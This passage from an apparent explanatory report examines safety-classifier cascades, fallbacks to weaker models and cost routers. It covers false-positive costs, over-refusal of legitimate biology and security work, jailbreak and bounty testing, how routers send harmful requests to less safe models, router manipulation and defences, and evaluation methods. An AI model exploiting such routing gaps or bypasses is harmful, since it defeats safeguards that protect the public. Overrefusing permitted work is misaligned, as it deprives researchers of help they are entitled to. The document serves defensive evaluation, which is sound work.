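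According to Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology fallbacks. The two 85% figures may come from the same test, but they describe different reductions. If dual-use research made up 10% of the original fallbacks and all of it still falls back, an 85% drop overall would require a drop of about 94% in the rest.

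Anthropic's cybersecurity figures have a similar ambiguity. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers, which Anthropic's announcement also describes as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Allowing a task reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to an Opus model.

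On misses, Anthropic has published more about cybersecurity than about biology:

- In cyber tests where flagged requests got no answer at all, Fable 5 made no progress, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers.
- An outside tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

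These results make a serious failure less likely, but they don't measure the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss in ordinary use. Amazon's bypass, which became known within days of the launch, was a kind of failure that none of these tests had revealed. Anthropic could probably estimate a miss rate from its traffic, since at launch it required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to find new attacks and false positives.

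### What users see

Users of Claude's own apps see a notice of every switch, and the conversation stays with the older model until they switch back. Flagged text in the history can then trigger the classifier again, as it can after a refusal.

The user may not have written the flagged text, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, uploaded files, search results and data from connected services. Someone who asks for a summary of the week's technology news could be switched from Fable 5 to a less capable model because one of the articles describes a piece of malware in detail. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message, but this may not help if the trigger was in a file the user still needs.

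People who use Claude through another company's product may not be told when an older model answers their request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that developers have to request the fallback in every API call, or a flagged request ends in a refusal. If the classifier acts before any text appears, a streamed answer starts with the older model's text, with no signal that the model has changed. Each answer's usage record lists every model that took part, so a developer can check it and tell the customer. In software that runs several agents at once, only the agent with the flagged request moves to the older model, so a single piece of work can combine output from both models.

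Fallbacks can also distort tests of a model's ability. Anthropic ran its benchmarks for Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on, so Opus models completed some of the tasks, and Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores. An outside evaluator who doesn't check which model answered could unknowingly measure a mix of models in the same way.

The sharpest dispute about notifying users concerned work on frontier language models. Anthropic's launch post listed three subjects with new safeguards: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A fourth, language-model development, appeared only in the much longer system card. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and noted that users are notified when those filters trigger. It called the undisclosed safeguards on language-model development the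 damaging part of the launch.

Anthropic then replaced them with a fallback to an Opus model. Its revised system card says these safeguards no longer differ in kind from the others. Constellation Research, reporting on the wider backlash against downgrades, thought Anthropic's promise to show every switch wouldn't satisfy everyone but was at least more transparent.

Attackers will take longer to learn how to avoid a safeguard they can't see. But harmless users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, and may mistake a deliberately limited answer for the best the model can do. For the same reason, a researcher comparing models could publish wrong results. A developer who expects many false alarms therefore has good reason to tell users whenever a request is sent to the less capable model.

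### What a switch costs

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier stopped before any output. It has since introduced charges for these requests in biology and two other categories, and they apply even when another model goes on to answer. A biologist whose request is flagged by mistake may therefore pay for Fable to read it and again for Opus to answer it. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the Fable charge for a 100,000-token request would be up to $1.

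Anthropic does cover another cost of switching models. A model can reuse its stored computations for text it has already processed, at 10% of the normal input price. A different model has to process the conversation from the beginning and store it again, which normally costs 125% or 200% of the normal input price. After a fallback to Opus, Anthropic charges only the 10% rate for the part of the conversation that was already stored. For 100,000 stored tokens, the user pays the normal price of 10,000 tokens instead of at least 125,000.

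These charges are small for an occasional false alarm but matter more to a laboratory whose requests fall back to the less capable model all day. They also weaken the claim that a false alarm only lowers the quality of the answer.

### Complaints from biologists and security researchers

On launch day, Willison (2026) observed in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that the guardrails triggered often enough that Anthropic had built new API features around them. This mattered mainly to security researchers and biologists, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are built to detect. Anthropic tells security workers to expect high fallback rates from Fable 5 and 5.1, and doesn't recommend either model for professional biology or drug development.

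These professionals lose a lot. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. These are the company's own results, but if they are even roughly right, a drug researcher who gets Opus 5 instead misses the main reason to use the newer model.

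Security researchers add that defenders need strong tools too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who welcomed the release and argued that a capability held by only 200 organisations barely helps the industry, while general access lets defenders work as fast as attackers. Fable 5's fallbacks reduced that benefit, since defenders also write exploits and stage attacks to test their own systems.

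Anthropic replies that in biology the worst outcome could be catastrophic and legitimate work can look identical to dangerous work. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also believes that Fable 5 could give an attacker help unavailable anywhere else, though outsiders can't easily verify this. In September, NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* reported some scepticism about Anthropic's claim to have found uses that could have contributed to biological weapons. Anthropic also judged that even the more capable Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk tier in its policy. Even so, a small chance of a very large harm can justify many false alarms, especially when the alternative was to delay the model for everyone.

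The reply is less convincing for cybersecurity, where one success usually does less harm and several other models can do much of the same work. Anthropic partly conceded the point when it allowed vulnerability searches in September.

### Verified access

For both groups, the developers' long-term answer is to check who the user is. A request to break into a server reads the same whether or not the owner has given permission, so no classifier can tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

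Anthropic runs two such schemes. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers models with fewer cyber restrictions. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does the same for biology and leaves the other safeguards in place. Before either scheme covered Mythos models, Anthropic offered these models to a limited group through Project Glasswing, which grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June. In September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

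Anthropic had widened both schemes by 9 November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the two models. Security teams could now apply for Mythos 5.2 and also for Opus 5.5, a model the cyber scheme had excluded a month earlier. For everyone else, Fable 5.2 still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

Verification confirms who holds an account but not how they will use it, and a thief could take over a verified account, so the developer still has to monitor its use. It also favours established organisations over students, independent researchers and people in countries the scheme doesn't yet cover. A virologist without verified access would do better to choose Opus 5 from the start, since it will answer most of their dual-use questions anyway and they won't pay for Fable to process them first.

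## When the cheaper model is also the less safe one

In a deliberate fallback, a classifier flags a request as dangerous and sends it to a model the developer has chosen. A cost router can send the same request to a cheap model without a safety check, because that model looks good enough for the job. If the cheap model also refuses less often, the operator saves money but gives more help to people who want to do harm.

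### Why a harmful request can look easy

A router like RouteLLM sends a request to the strong model only if the estimated chance that this model will give the better answer reaches a threshold. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a former partner. The request is short and needs no specialist knowledge, so almost any model can write the letter. If the router estimates a 12% chance that the strong model will give the better answer, and the threshold is 25%, it sends the request to the cheap model.

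The estimate may well be correct, since the two letters would probably be about equally good. But the operator wants neither written, so it matters more which model is likely to refuse. Training the router on users' votes between answers can even make it favor the wrong model. If the strong model refuses and the weak one complies, a user who wanted the letter will probably vote for the weak one, and the router learns that such requests don't need the strong model.

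*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial check, because it lists the median scores that four RouteLLM routers gave to 250 harmful prompts and to three sets of ordinary questions. Two of the routers gave the harmful prompts the lowest median. For the one based on BERT, it was 0.42, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the ordinary sets. If an operator set that router's threshold to send half of any one ordinary set to the strong model, more than half of the harmful prompts would go to the weak one. The other two routers didn't show this pattern.

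Commercial routing also depends partly on difficulty. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-5's router chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the tools it needs and what the user says they want.

### Where five routers sent harmful requests

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (April 2025), Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested three RouteLLM routers on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. They also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models. One chose between two sizes of Llama 3, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

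The table shows the share of each kind of request that went to the weaker model.

| Router | Harmful requests | Very simple sums | Easy coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 96% | 0% | 0.2% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 92% | 2% | 0% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 31% | 30% | 76% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 90% | 36% | 93% |

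Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. So for plainly worded requests, the first three figures in the harmful column are also the shares that would get a harmful answer. If GPT-4o handled everything, none would. The gap was smaller for requests reworded to be persuasive, because GPT-4o complied with 60% of those.

The RouteLLM routers sent one-step sums to GPT-4o, although Mistral-7B or a similar model could have done them, so the routers evidently weren't measuring difficulty alone. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers rely on the category of a request, so an operator can't use the difficulty of a harmful request to predict which model will receive it.

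The paper doesn't settle why the routers sent harmful requests to the weak model. For 45 of the 48 requests that went there, it reports very similar examples in the training data, and it suggests that this data might contain a backdoor. But it also reports that the training examples closest to AdvBench mostly favored the strong model, which would be expected to make the routers send harmful requests to the strong model instead.

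The Bedrock results are harder to interpret because the paper gives no compliance rates for those models. Sending 90% of harmful requests to Haiku does no damage if Haiku refuses them as reliably as Sonnet does. That router also sent most easy coding problems to Haiku, so this pattern wasn't specific to harmful requests.

Prompts with personal data gave a different result. Kassem and colleagues took 200 real chatbot prompts that contained details such as health information or job applications. The router split them about evenly, sending slightly more to GPT-4o, and the researchers saw no cause for concern. But an even split doesn't show that the data is safe, because if an operator runs the small model on its own machines and rents the large one, every prompt sent to the large model leaves the organisation.

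### From routing shares to harmful answers

If a router sends a share *w* of harmful requests to the weak model, which complies at rate *c*<sub>w</sub>, and the rest to the strong model, which complies at rate *c*<sub>s</sub>, then

overall compliance = *w* × *c*<sub>w</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *c*<sub>s</sub>

Suppose the small model in a cascade handles 90% of harmful requests and complies with 20% of those, while the strong model handles the rest and complies with 2%. The cascade then complies with 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2% of harmful requests, compared with 2% for the strong model alone.

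The figures from Zhang, Xu and colleagues fit this formula. GPT-4o complied with 10.4% of their 250 harmful prompts, and the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, complied with 76%. They set each router's threshold so that half of the prompts went to each model, which gives a predicted compliance rate of 43.2%. The four routers' actual rates were between 40.4% and 45.2%, so they were about as safe as choosing between the two models at random.

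An operator therefore needs to know what share of harmful requests goes to the small model. A router that sends 50% of all traffic to that model might send it 90% of the harmful requests, and the operator couldn't tell this from the overall figure.

### A test with newer models

GPT-4o, Mistral-7B and the pair of models in *RerouteGuard* are all dated. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026). It covers 12 openly available models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3.5 family. The researchers ran 38,869 prompts through every model at 12 limits on answer length. About half of the prompts were ordinary tasks, and the rest tested what they call security.

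Seven existing routers were scored on a scale where 0 means no better than random choice and 100 means always choosing the best option. All seven did worse on security prompts than on ordinary ones. The best router overall scored 49.4 on ordinary prompts and 39.1 on security prompts. On security prompts from unfamiliar sources, its score fell to 0.3, and four of the other routers did worse than random.

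The study defines "security" broadly. About 29% of its security prompts are harmful requests, including cyber ones, and the rest test such things as bias, leaks of personal data and resistance to malicious instructions. The study therefore supports the general point that routers trained on answer quality choose badly when safety matters, but it doesn't update the 96% figure.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues propose a router that predicts usefulness and security separately. A small probe estimates the probability *w* that a prompt is a security prompt, and the router gives each model the score

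(1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × security

before taking cost into account. Suppose a general model scores 0.90 for usefulness and 0.60 for security, while a security-tuned one scores 0.60 and 0.95. For the threatening letter, a *w* of 0.95 gives the general model 0.615 and the security-tuned one about 0.93, so the second gets the request. If the probe misreads the letter as ordinary correspondence and gives a *w* of 0.10, the scores are 0.87 and about 0.64, and the request goes to the less safe model.

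On the researchers' own benchmark, this design scored 72.0 on familiar security prompts and 47.3 on unfamiliar ones, far ahead of the other routers. The drop came largely from the probe, which detected 99.6% of familiar security prompts but only 74.2% of unfamiliar ones. *False Floors (2026)* also concerns how evaluations of safety routers fail under distribution shift.

### Whether smaller models are less safe

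The two earlier studies pair models from different companies, so the smaller models may be less safe for reasons other than size. GPT-4o may refuse more than Mistral-7B mainly because OpenAI trained it harder to refuse.

Model size was a poor guide to security in the October 2026 study. Foundation-Sec-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Cisco built for security work, ranked first of 12 for security. Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times as large, ranked ninth. On usefulness, Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth and Foundation-Sec-8B ranked ninth.

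Evidence from Anthropic's models is mixed on whether the cheaper model is less safe. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* classes Haiku 4.5 as a small model, and The Decoder reports that it costs a third as much as Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's automated tests, Haiku 4.5 misbehaved significantly less often than Sonnet 4.5 or the larger Opus 4.1, according to the launch text in CMSWire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Haiku 4.5*. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its recent, more capable Opus and Mythos models, though better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures.

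These assessments cover a model's general behavior, including sycophancy, so they don't give the rate at which each model answers harmful requests. An operator still has to measure that rate for every model in the pool. The same applies to any service that moves users to a smaller model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when they reach a usage limit.

A model can behave better than another and still have weaker safeguards around it. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 because its tests found that Haiku posed only limited risks of helping someone make weapons. A router that moves a biology request from Sonnet to Haiku therefore sends it to a model that misbehaves less but has lighter protections. This is reasonable if Anthropic is right about Haiku's limited ability. Similarly, Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range,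 lacks the activation classifiers that protect the two larger models.

### Defending the router itself

Crafted input can change which model a router chooses. To defend against this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a small classifier that checks each request before it reaches the router. RerouteGuard compares the request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons mark it as manipulated.

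In tests against three known kinds of attack, the defence was right at least 99% of the time. Each check takes about 9 milliseconds, while the routers take between 40 milliseconds and 8 seconds. Existing defences were much less accurate. Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, also flagged nearly every ordinary request, and Llama Guard did about as well as guessing. Having four routers vote on the choice of model barely helped.

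The paper gives RerouteGuard's average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. RerouteGuard was 96% accurate on 11,421 hard but honest questions, so it would have blocked roughly 460 of them. A service could send flagged requests to its safest model instead of blocking them. Honest users would then get answers, but attackers trying to run up the service's costs would succeed.

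Attackers who adapted to the defence still failed completely if they could see only its scores. Those with full access to its internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with at least 86% without the defence.

RerouteGuard solves only part of the safety problem. It was tested on harmless questions that attackers had manipulated to reach the expensive model, so its performance on harmful requests manipulated to reach a cheap one is uncertain. It also isn't designed to stop harmful requests that nobody has manipulated. The RouteLLM routers sent such requests to Mistral-7B.

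### Four remedies and what they cost

An operator can screen requests before routing them, put the same guard on every model, send requests on risky subjects to the safer model, or remove unsafe models from the pool. The next table applies each remedy to the earlier example, using invented prices and error rates.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. The router sends 90% of the harmful requests and 70% of the harmless ones to the small model. The small model costs $0.001 per request and the large one $0.02. The screen and the guard both have 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The screen costs $0.0001 per request, and the guard costs $0.0003 because it also reads the answer. A safer small model would comply with 3% of harmful requests and cost $0.002.

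| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost router alone | 182 | 0 | $6,700 |
| Screen first and block | 36 | 9,990 | $6,700 |
| Same guard on every answer | 36 | 9,990 | $7,000 |
| Screen first and send flagged requests to the large model | 52 | 0 | $6,900 |
| Replace the small model with a safer one | 29 | 0 | $7,400 |
| Large model for everything | 20 | 0 | $20,000 |

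**Screening before routing** costs almost nothing here, because the operator doesn't pay to answer the requests that the screen blocks. The figure of 36 is based on the assumption that the screen's misses are unrelated to what the models will answer. If the screen missed exactly the requests that the models comply with, it would prevent no harmful answers. It may also block too many harmless requests. An operator can reduce both problems by using a better screen only where it is needed. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes SafeRoute, which uses a small guard model for most requests and a large one for the hard cases.

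**Using the same guard on every model** removes the difference in safeguards, although the models may still differ in how often they refuse. In the example, the guard adds 30% to the price of the small model but only 1.5% to the price of the large one. This gives operators a financial reason to leave the guard off the small model, which may need it more. Companies do sometimes use the same protections across models, as when Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

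**Sending risky requests to the large model** avoids blocking harmless users, but it depends on the classifier recognising the risk. The service in the example would answer 21 harmful requests at the 99.6% recall that the October 2026 probe reached on familiar prompts, and 62 at 74.2% recall. The probe also wrongly flagged 13.3% of ordinary prompts from unfamiliar sources. Sending that share of harmless traffic to the large model would add about $1,800, or 26%, to the bill.

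This remedy is the reverse of a deliberate fallback. The large model in the example complies a tenth as often as the small one, so sending it a harmful request reduces the help an attacker can expect, unless its answers are more than ten times as useful. They aren't for a threatening letter, but they might be for advanced virology. A service may therefore need to send some subjects to the large model and others, such as virology, to the small one, or refuse the second group altogether.

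**Removing the unsafe model** is the only remedy here that works without detecting anything. It gives the best result short of using the large model for everything. Adding the screen would reduce the 29 harmful answers to about 6. No threshold would have made Mistral-7B safe for the harmful requests it received. But a safer small model may be less useful, as Cisco's was, so the router may have to send more ordinary traffic to the large one. The operator should choose models by their measured compliance with harmful requests rather than by size. In the October 2026 study, removing the smaller models would have discarded the one that ranked first for security.

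Long conversations also cause problems for the remedies that depend on a classifier. According to *MultiTurnRoute*, existing routers treat each request in isolation. A service might correctly send the request for a threatening letter to its safer model, which refuses. If the user then writes "make it shorter and leave out the names", that message looks harmless and easy, so the router could hand the whole conversation to the cheap model. The operator can prevent this by keeping a conversation on the safer model once any message has been flagged, but then pays the large model's price for every later message.

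## Testing a cascade before and after release

An operator can't tell from a cascade's design how well any of these remedies will work. Before release, the operator can test the system on requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. After release, almost none of the requests have labels, so the operator needs other ways to find mistakes.

### Each stage, then the whole system

The operator first runs every stage on the same labelled requests, including those that a later stage would not normally see. Keeping all the scores lets the operator try other thresholds without running the classifiers again. The operator then sends the same requests through the assembled system to see what a user would have received.

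Suppose the test set for a screening cascade contains 300 harmful requests. The first stage misses 12, and the second clears 40 of the 288 it receives, so 52 requests reach the model that answers. This model refuses 30 of them and gives harmful answers to the other 22, which is 7.3% of the 300. The recalls of the two stages (96% and 86%) are not enough to calculate that rate, because it also depends on how often the model refuses the requests that reach it.

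Testing every system on the same requests also makes comparisons more informative. Suppose a cascade allows 22 harmful answers, and a single classifier that costs as much to run allows 18. If both systems fail on 12 of the same requests, the cascade alone fails on 10 others and the classifier alone fails on 6. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time, so this test gives no good reason to prefer either.

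### Holding out whole categories of harm

Engineers usually divide labelled requests at random, tuning the system on one part and testing it on the other. If the collection includes requests about explosives, some will land in each part, so the test measures how well the system handles a kind of harm it was tuned on. To find out how it handles a new kind, engineers have to leave a whole category out of the tuning data, test on that category, and repeat this for the others. The same method works for languages and prompt lengths. For example, when Google tested its Gemini probes on long prompts, it found failures that had not appeared on short ones.

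*False Floors*, an October 2026 preprint by Bhatti and Vaddina of Quantiphi Analytics, measures how much this matters. Its main data, from the public benchmark HELM Safety, are the recorded answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. For each model, the researchers trained a simple predictor to estimate from a request's wording whether the model would answer it harmfully.

They scored the predictors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a predictor gives a higher risk score to a request that drew a harmful answer than to one that didn't. The average was 0.856 when they split the requests at random and 0.651 when they held out whole categories. With a random split, a predictor can learn which categories a model handles badly, but this doesn't help with a category it has never seen. Replacing the word counts with the output of an 8-billion-parameter text encoder raised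 the average for held-out categories only to 0.690.

An operator should report both results, since the random split estimates performance on more of the same traffic and the held-out split estimates performance on a new kind of misuse.

### Choosing the baseline without the test answers

A router that picks among several models should do better than the best single model, or the operator could use that model for everything. But the result depends on how the evaluator decides which single model is best, for example, when the test requests come from categories that were not in the tuning data.

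| System | Harmful answers to 100 tuning requests | Harmful answers to 100 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 |
| Model B | 14 | 12 |
| Router | not needed | 16 |

An operator who had only the tuning results would choose model A, which gives 20 harmful answers in 100 on the test. The router gives 16, so it is an improvement. An evaluator who chooses the best single model from the test results will pick model B, which gives 12, and the router then appears worse by 4. No operator could have known to choose B before the test. Choosing the baseline in hindsight lowers its count by 8 harmful answers in 100, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

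Bhatti and Vaddina measured this advantage on the HELM data. It was 0.003 to 0.030 with random splits, or 0.3 to 3 more harmful answers per 100 requests. With categories held out it was 0.045 to 0.113. The advantage grows with the number of models, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that happens to do well on the test. These are the rates of harmful answers with categories held out:

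| Models to choose from | Best single model, chosen in hindsight | Best single model, chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The gap for two models was 4.3 points in this run and 4.5 in a separate one. With all 44 models, every held-out group of requests had at least one model that gave no harmful answers, so no router could have beaten that baseline.

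Even the fairer comparison gives little support for routing. In 82% to 91% of the tests with small pools, the router sent every held-out request to the model the operator would have chosen in advance. Almost all of its average gain came from sometimes picking a better single model, and almost none from matching requests to models. With random splits, this matching did help, and the router beat even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points. So whether a safety router is worth building depends largely on how often new kinds of harmful request appear.

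Choosing the baseline in hindsight is sometimes harmless. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large comparison of router accuracy, uses a baseline chosen this way and concludes that several recent routers, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple alternative. Bhatti and Vaddina checked its published results and found that hindsight gave the baseline no advantage with the full pool of 20 models.

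Setting aside separate questions for the final test takes little effort. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) split each dataset in half. They used the first half to choose the best single model, set thresholds and train routers, and used the second only once, for the final test. They also show that choosing the best model on the test questions makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. On 300 science questions, a perfect choice among eight models for each question would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval for this gap was 6.6 to 13.6 points, but an interval that allowed for the selection was 1.6 to 18.1.

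### How far to trust the figures

The direction of the bias described in *False Floors* is certain, because a baseline chosen after seeing the answers can't do worse than one chosen without them. The size of the bias is much less certain. Only three of seven collections of safety tests passed the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance, and only the HELM collection showed a large effect. On AIR-Bench 2024, with 87 models and 5,694 requests, hindsight improved the baseline by about half a point when categories were held out, while the researchers had predicted at least two points.

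The HELM result also depends on which AI judges score the answers. Two had scored them, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge rated it harmful. If only the GPT-based judge's scores are used, the advantage of hindsight with all 44 models falls from 11.3 points to 1.2. For pairs of models, the effect holds with each judge's scores separately, but much of it comes from the copyright category, which contains 100 of the 393 requests.

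The tests are mostly single questions in English, and some of the recorded answers come from models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study is also about choosing which model answers, so its figures are of little use for estimating the recall of a screening classifier. An operator should adopt the study's method but not assume that the 11-point bias applies to its own cascade.

### Comparing a cascade with its own small model

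The small model alone is another baseline that is easy to forget. Bhatti and Vaddina tested 96 systems that sent low-risk requests to a cheap model and the rest to a stronger one. They call these cascades, though each system chose a model before generating an answer, as a router does. The data came from AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions while using tools.

Thirteen of the systems did less harm than the best mix of single models with the same planned budget, and still completed at least 70% of users' tasks. In 12 of the 13, the reduction in harm came from the cheap model, not from escalation. The cheap model alone did no harm on the same tests, and escalating some requests raised the harm rate to 0.27%. In the thirteenth system, escalation reduced the harm rate from 5.9% to 0.3%.

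The 12 systems all used the same cheap model with different thresholds and prompts, and its developers had trained it to resist such instructions. The systems so count as roughly one piece of evidence. An operator who had compared them only with the expensive model would have credited the cascade with a saving that came from switching to a cheaper model.

### Counting wrongly refused requests

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a low harm rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. In the HELM data, the model with the lowest harm refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. If the median model refused 5% of harmless requests, this one would refuse 8.1%.

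In a cascade, the operator should count harmless requests that the system refuses separately from those it hands to another model, because a refusal usually does the user more damage. Even then, a count doesn't show what happens to people afterwards. *RAW* (2026), which presents a way to measure the effects of refusals in a running service, recommends logging four things:

- whether the model refused;
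- a numerical summary of what the request was about;
- a risk score from a moderation classifier;
- whether the user was still taking part by the third turn.

With these, an operator can compare users whose risky-looking requests the model refused with users who asked similar things and got an answer.

### How many harmful requests a test needs

A classifier that catches all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. At a 1% miss rate, the chance of no misses in 300 independent requests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance is smaller at higher rates, so the test rules out miss rates much above 1% with 95% confidence.

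The general rule is that no failures in *n* cases gives an upper limit of 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Every miss raises the number of cases needed:

| Misses in the test | To claim a miss rate under 5% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
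|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 requests | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 155 | 775 | 7,750 |

These numbers apply to each claim separately, so an operator who wants to claim a miss rate under 1% for each of seven categories needs at least 2,100 harmful requests. The HELM data has 393, an average of 56 per category. Even if a cascade missed none of the 56, its true miss rate in that category could still be about 5%.

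The requests must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 300, because a classifier that detects one version will probably detect most of the others. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing a request until it gets through.

### A silent trial on live traffic

Once the cascade passes these tests, the operator can run it silently. The cascade processes real requests and records what it would have done, while the existing system still makes the decisions. Anthropic tested its probe-based cascade this way before relying on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same method for software that controls computer networks, and advises continuing until the new controller's estimated risk is stable across different traffic patterns and equipment failures.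 For a cascade, the trial would have to be long enough to include weekends, busy hours and every language the service supports.

A silent trial measures the escalation rate, the delay and the load on the second stage. Reviewers can also read a sample of the requests the system would have refused, before any user is turned away.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives an example from a monitor that checks the output of AI agents. On its first day of silent running, a rule against repeated boilerplate text flagged star ratings that about ten sources repeated for good reason. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This is good evidence that they fixed the fault, but it is still consistent with false alarms on up to 11% of days. It also doesn't show that the monitor would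 detect a real failure.

Missed requests are the hardest thing to measure on live traffic because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose the first stage passes 950,000 of a million requests, and reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and find nothing harmful. The upper limit on the harmful share of passed requests is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so up to 950 of them could still be harmful. If the service receives only about 100 harmful requests per million, the review provides almost no information about recall.

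Reviewers will find more misses per hour of reading if they run the second stage on a large random sample of passed requests, then read what it flags along with extra requests that scored just below the first stage's threshold. They won't find the misses that the second stage would miss too.

### Logging which model answered

When a user complains about an answer, the operator needs to know which route the request took. The log for each request should include the model the user asked for, the exact version that answered, each stage's version, score and threshold, and whether the system refused or used a fallback. Without these details, an engineer can't tell whether a harmful answer got through because the first stage failed to flag the request, the second stage cleared it, or a fallback model answered it.

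*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes attaching much of this information to every answer as a "route receipt". Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving tools on 29 April 2026. Several reported parts of the route, such as the model the router selected, but none gave customers a complete record for each answer that they could keep. Schmalbach is an independent researcher promoting his own format, and providers may have added fields since. Anthropic's usage records, for instance, now list every model that took part in an answer.

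The exact model version matters because some model names are aliases. Google's "latest" names, for example, point to a newer model whenever Google releases one. An operator who uses one of these names could be running a cascade with thresholds set for a different model.

### Checking thresholds again after a change

A threshold is only valid for the models and traffic it was tuned on. If a new version of a classifier gives all harmful requests slightly lower scores, the old threshold will miss more of them, even if the new classifier ranks requests better. The operator should keep a fixed set of labelled requests and rerun the relevant tests on it after every change.

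| What changed | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| First-stage classifier | Its recall and escalation rate, then the whole system |
| Second-stage classifier | Its recall and false positive rate on escalated requests |
| Model that answers | How often it complies with requests the classifiers miss, and the accuracy of any probe that reads its activations |
| Fallback model | How often it complies with flagged requests, and how useful its answers are |
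| Traffic | Escalation and refusal rates by subject, language and length |

Changes in traffic are easy to miss. In the chatbot logs used for *RAW*, the overall refusal rate tripled during data collection. An operator can set an automatic alarm for such shifts, but it will sometimes fail. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this kind of alarm on four safety classifiers in 800 simulated cases. The alarm detected the shift in 91.5% of cases, but in 5.6% it went off on a matching stream in which nothing had changed. In 86.8% of cases, it detected the shift and stayed silent on the matching stream. When an alarm goes off, the operator should label some recent requests and test again before changing the threshold.

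### Independent checks of deployed cascades

There seems to be no published independent audit of how much harmful content a deployed cascade misses, at least among research preprints. Outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute have found ways past deployed safeguards, but their attacks don't show how common failures are in ordinary use.

A study can include a deployed fallback without testing how safe it is. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on 89 programming tasks with its standard fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, because that is what an organisation would use. The study measured how security restrictions affected the success and cost of coding agents, so its results don't show whether the classifiers missed any dangerous requests.

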